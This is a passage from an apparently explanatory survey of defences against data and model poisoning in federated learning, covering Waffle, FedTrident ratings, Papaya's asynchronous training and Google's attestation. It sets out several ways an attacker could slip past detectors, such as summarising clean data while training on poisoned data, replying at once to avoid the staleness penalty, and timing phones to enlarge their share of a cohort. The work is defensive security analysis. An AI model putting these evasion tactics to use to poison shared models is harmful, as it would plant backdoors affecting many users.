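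Excluding the malicious clients made little difference to the final model, because their noisy and blurred data had done little harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.7% with plain averaging, 49.6% with Waffle and 50.3% when only honest clients trained. Licciardi and colleagues leave backdoors, manipulated updates and attackers with many false identities to future work.

Waffle adds no time to later rounds, and it doesn't need an honest majority. But each client computes its own summary, so a malicious one could summarise clean data and then train on poisoned data. Waffle is therefore better suited to finding broken sensors than to stopping a determined attacker. The server would also miss a client whose camera fails halfway through training, unless it repeated the check.

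Before training, Google's system requires a phone to prove through Android's remote attestation that the device and its app are genuine. Attestation doesn't examine the data, but it could make Waffle harder to cheat if the verified app computed the summary from the same data it trained on.

Google also tests the training task itself. The server accepts a task only after its tests pass in simulation and on every software version the task is meant to support. This can catch a bug before it makes thousands of honest phones send bad updates.

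### Before merging

Most of the detectors in earlier sections check updates after they arrive and before the server merges them. The check delays each new model, but it is the last chance to keep a bad update out of the model. If the check misses one, the next cohort downloads a model that contains it.

FedTrident also uses each result to decide whether a vehicle may keep taking part. Every vehicle starts with a rating of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating rises by 0.05 when the server accepts an update. It falls by 0.15 for a first flag, 0.30 for a second in a row and 0.45 for a third. The server excludes the vehicle when its rating reaches zero.

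Three flags in a row therefore exclude a new vehicle, and four exclude a vehicle with a perfect rating of 1. An attacker that the server flags only every other time would last for 15 submissions, more than an average vehicle makes in the 60-round run.

Liu and Papadimitratos assume that vehicles use short-lived certificates from a shared authority. These hide a vehicle's identity but let the server link its updates within a training run, so the server can keep such ratings. The authority can also revoke the certificates, which makes it harder for an excluded vehicle to return under a new name.

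### After merging and before release

A check after merging need not delay training, but the server must keep what it needs to undo the merge. The system in the multiple sclerosis study kept only the final round's model, so its operators couldn't have gone back to an earlier one. *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, a guide to running such projects, recommends saving copies of the model so that training can resume after a failure. Those copies would also let operators roll back the model after an attack.

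Phones could help with this check too. Google's system can send them evaluation tasks, which measure a model's performance on local data that the phone didn't use for training. BaFFLe's validators also test models on local data, but they need a history of past models as well.

The final check happens before release. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a standard launch process with manual quality checks and live A/B tests, in which some devices use the new model while others keep the old one. Google's system doesn't use the model for user-visible predictions during training, so a poisoned model can reach many phones at that stage without affecting what their owners see.

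A release test can stop a model that has become worse overall, but it will probably miss a backdoor if nobody in the test uses the trigger. An A/B test also gives the new model to some real users, exposing them to any backdoor that earlier checks missed.

A failed release test also comes too late to identify the client responsible if the server has kept no individual updates. Google's system deliberately keeps no logs of them, so that nobody can steal the logs. Without stored updates, the server couldn't use them to repair the model either.

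| Place of the check | What it delays | What a bad update can reach before the check | What it can reach if the check misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The client's first round | Nothing | Every round the client joins |
| Before merging | Each new shared model | The server | The shared model and later cohorts |
| After merging | Nothing, if training continues meanwhile | The shared model and the next cohorts | The finished model |
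| Before release | The release | The finished model and some test users | All users |

These checks work best together, because each can catch problems that the others miss. A release test can't replace a check before merging, because a problem found only at release may force the operator to throw away days of training.

### When there is no cohort to compare

In asynchronous training, clients start and finish at different times, and the server doesn't wait for a whole cohort. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system and a test of it on nearly 100 million Android phones. The server made a new model whenever 100 updates had arrived. Up to about 2,300 phones trained at once, each with a four-minute limit.

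Meta chose this asynchronous design because synchronous training has to wait for the slowest phones. When a synchronous system waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone's training. In another test, the asynchronous system received a million updates in 18.3 hours, or about 15 per second. At that rate, a server that merges updates in batches of 100 produces a new model about every 6.6 seconds.

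A five-second check is less of a problem in asynchronous training than in a two-second synchronous round, because the phones keep training while the server checks. But the server still has to check updates as fast as they arrive. If one machine took eight seconds to check 100 updates and they arrived faster than that, the queue would grow until the operator added another machine.

The larger difficulty is that clients start training from different models. Huba and colleagues define an update's staleness as the number of new models the server has made since the client began training. With 1,300 phones training at once, about 1,300 updates arrive while an average phone trains. The server makes a new model every 100 updates, so that phone's update is about 13 models old. At 15 updates per second, a phone that takes the full four minutes returns an update about 36 models old.

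Honest updates can look malicious because they are stale. In the earlier one-parameter example, the client's error was (w − 5)², so its gradient was 2(w − 5). Suppose an honest client starts at w = 1 and computes a gradient of −8. By the time it reports, other clients have moved the model to w = 6, where a fresh client with the same data computes +2. The stale gradient has the opposite sign and is four times as large, so it looks like a sign-flipping attack.

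A server could adapt its detector in several ways:

- **Correct for the model's movement.** FLDetector's formula uses the curvature, which is 2 here, to predict what the stale client would have sent from the current model. This gives −8 + 2 · (6 − 1) = +2, the same as the fresh client's gradient. With a real model, the server can only estimate the curvature, and the error may grow with staleness.
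- **Compare clients that started from the same model.** At Meta's settings, about 100 phones start from each model, which is enough for a comparison. But their updates return over several minutes, and waiting for all of them would remove the advantage of asynchronous training. The server could compare each update with those that have already returned.
- **Keep a reference for each model.** A server using FLTrust could train on its own data from every model and compare each client with the matching reference. With a four-minute limit, it would have to keep about 36 references.

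Papaya gives stale updates less weight, which limits the harm they do when they no longer fit the model. An attacker can avoid this penalty by skipping training and replying at once. Papaya also gives more weight to clients that trained on more examples, so a client might gain influence by overstating how many it used. To prevent this, Liu and Papadimitratos give all vehicles in their system equal weight.

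Rejecting stale updates would also exclude useful clients. Huba and colleagues found that slow phones often had the most training data. When a synchronous version discarded the slowest phones' updates, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 48 to 73 for users with the most data. It was 39 in the asynchronous version.

In Papaya, secure aggregation rules out all three adaptations because the server sees only masked updates. Papaya's trusted hardware only removes the masks from the total, so each phone sends it a 16-byte key instead of its update. To run a detector inside the hardware, the server would have to send it every full update. Huba and colleagues estimate that transferring 100 updates of 20 megabytes each would take about 0.65 seconds, not counting the check itself.

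### What operators describe

Attestation is the only protection against poisoning that Bonawitz and colleagues describe for Google's system. They say it gives some protection against compromised phones, but they don't address "content farms", which use large numbers of genuine phones to influence a model. Phones also take part anonymously, so the server can't keep a record of each one's behaviour.

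The automatic alarms in Google's system monitor the health of the training system, using measures such as error rates and how long training runs on a phone. They helped engineers discover that many more phones were dropping out than expected. A poisoned update that arrives on time and causes no errors wouldn't set them off.

Huba and colleagues do not describe a detector for individual clients in Papaya. Both accounts are several years old, and companies may keep their defences private for security reasons, so current systems may run more checks than these accounts describe.

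The German hospitals used plain federated averaging, which Babendererde and colleagues chose as a simple baseline. Their software, TheODen, has a replaceable merging step, so an operator could add a detector there. They built TheODen mainly because, by their account, general-purpose frameworks such as Flower and NVIDIA FLARE required hospitals to change their firewall or network settings before training could start.

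The radiology guide describes a case in which data it calls malicious passed the project's validation checks, and only the model's poor performance at particular sites revealed the problem. The guide recommends inspecting the data by hand to find invalid samples, so by "malicious" it may mean only faulty. Manual inspection works in either case and is feasible for a hospital's images, but not for the data on a million phones.

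### How many clients can an attacker control?

An attacker would need a million phones to control 10% of Google's 10 million daily devices, and 10% is a low share in most experiments. The attacker would have to buy the phones, infect them or get past attestation, so controlling that many seems unlikely. Han and colleagues, who designed CustodianFL, also argue that attacks on real systems are infrequent.

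Suppose instead that an attacker controls 1,000 phones, or 0.01% of the total. With 500 phones per round, a malicious phone would take part about once every 20 rounds. Over those 20 rounds, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 500 honest phones. If the server limits the length of updates, one malicious phone in 500 can do little harm by itself, and a strict detector might do more damage than the attacker.

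However, the attacker's share of a cohort can be much larger than its share of all phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) notes that servers have limited control over who takes part, because phones train only when they meet local conditions. An attacker could meet these conditions all day by keeping its phones idle, charging and on wi-fi. If all 1,000 of its phones offered to take part when only 20,000 phones were available, they would make up 5% of the candidates, or about 25 in a cohort of 500.

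The attacker's share of participating phones also depends on the time of day. Bonawitz and colleagues found that, in a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest time as at the quietest. If the attacker's phones were always available, their share would be about four times as high at the quietest time as at the busiest. The server could reduce this risk by limiting how often each phone takes part, but it would need a way to recognise returning phones.

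Even a small share of attackers can harm the model if the server doesn't limit the length of updates. With a limit, 1,000 malicious phones could still send about 150 malicious updates over 3,000 rounds if they were available as often as other phones. Whether that is enough to create a lasting backdoor depends on how quickly training on honest updates removes it.

The argument that attackers are few doesn't hold for small groups. One bad hospital is a third of a three-hospital project and a tenth of a ten-hospital one. Vehicles may also be at risk because many of them can run the same software. Liu and Papadimitratos allow for malware that takes over vehicles after they have joined. If one flaw affected every car of a popular model, the malicious share of the fleet could go from zero to a large fraction between rounds.
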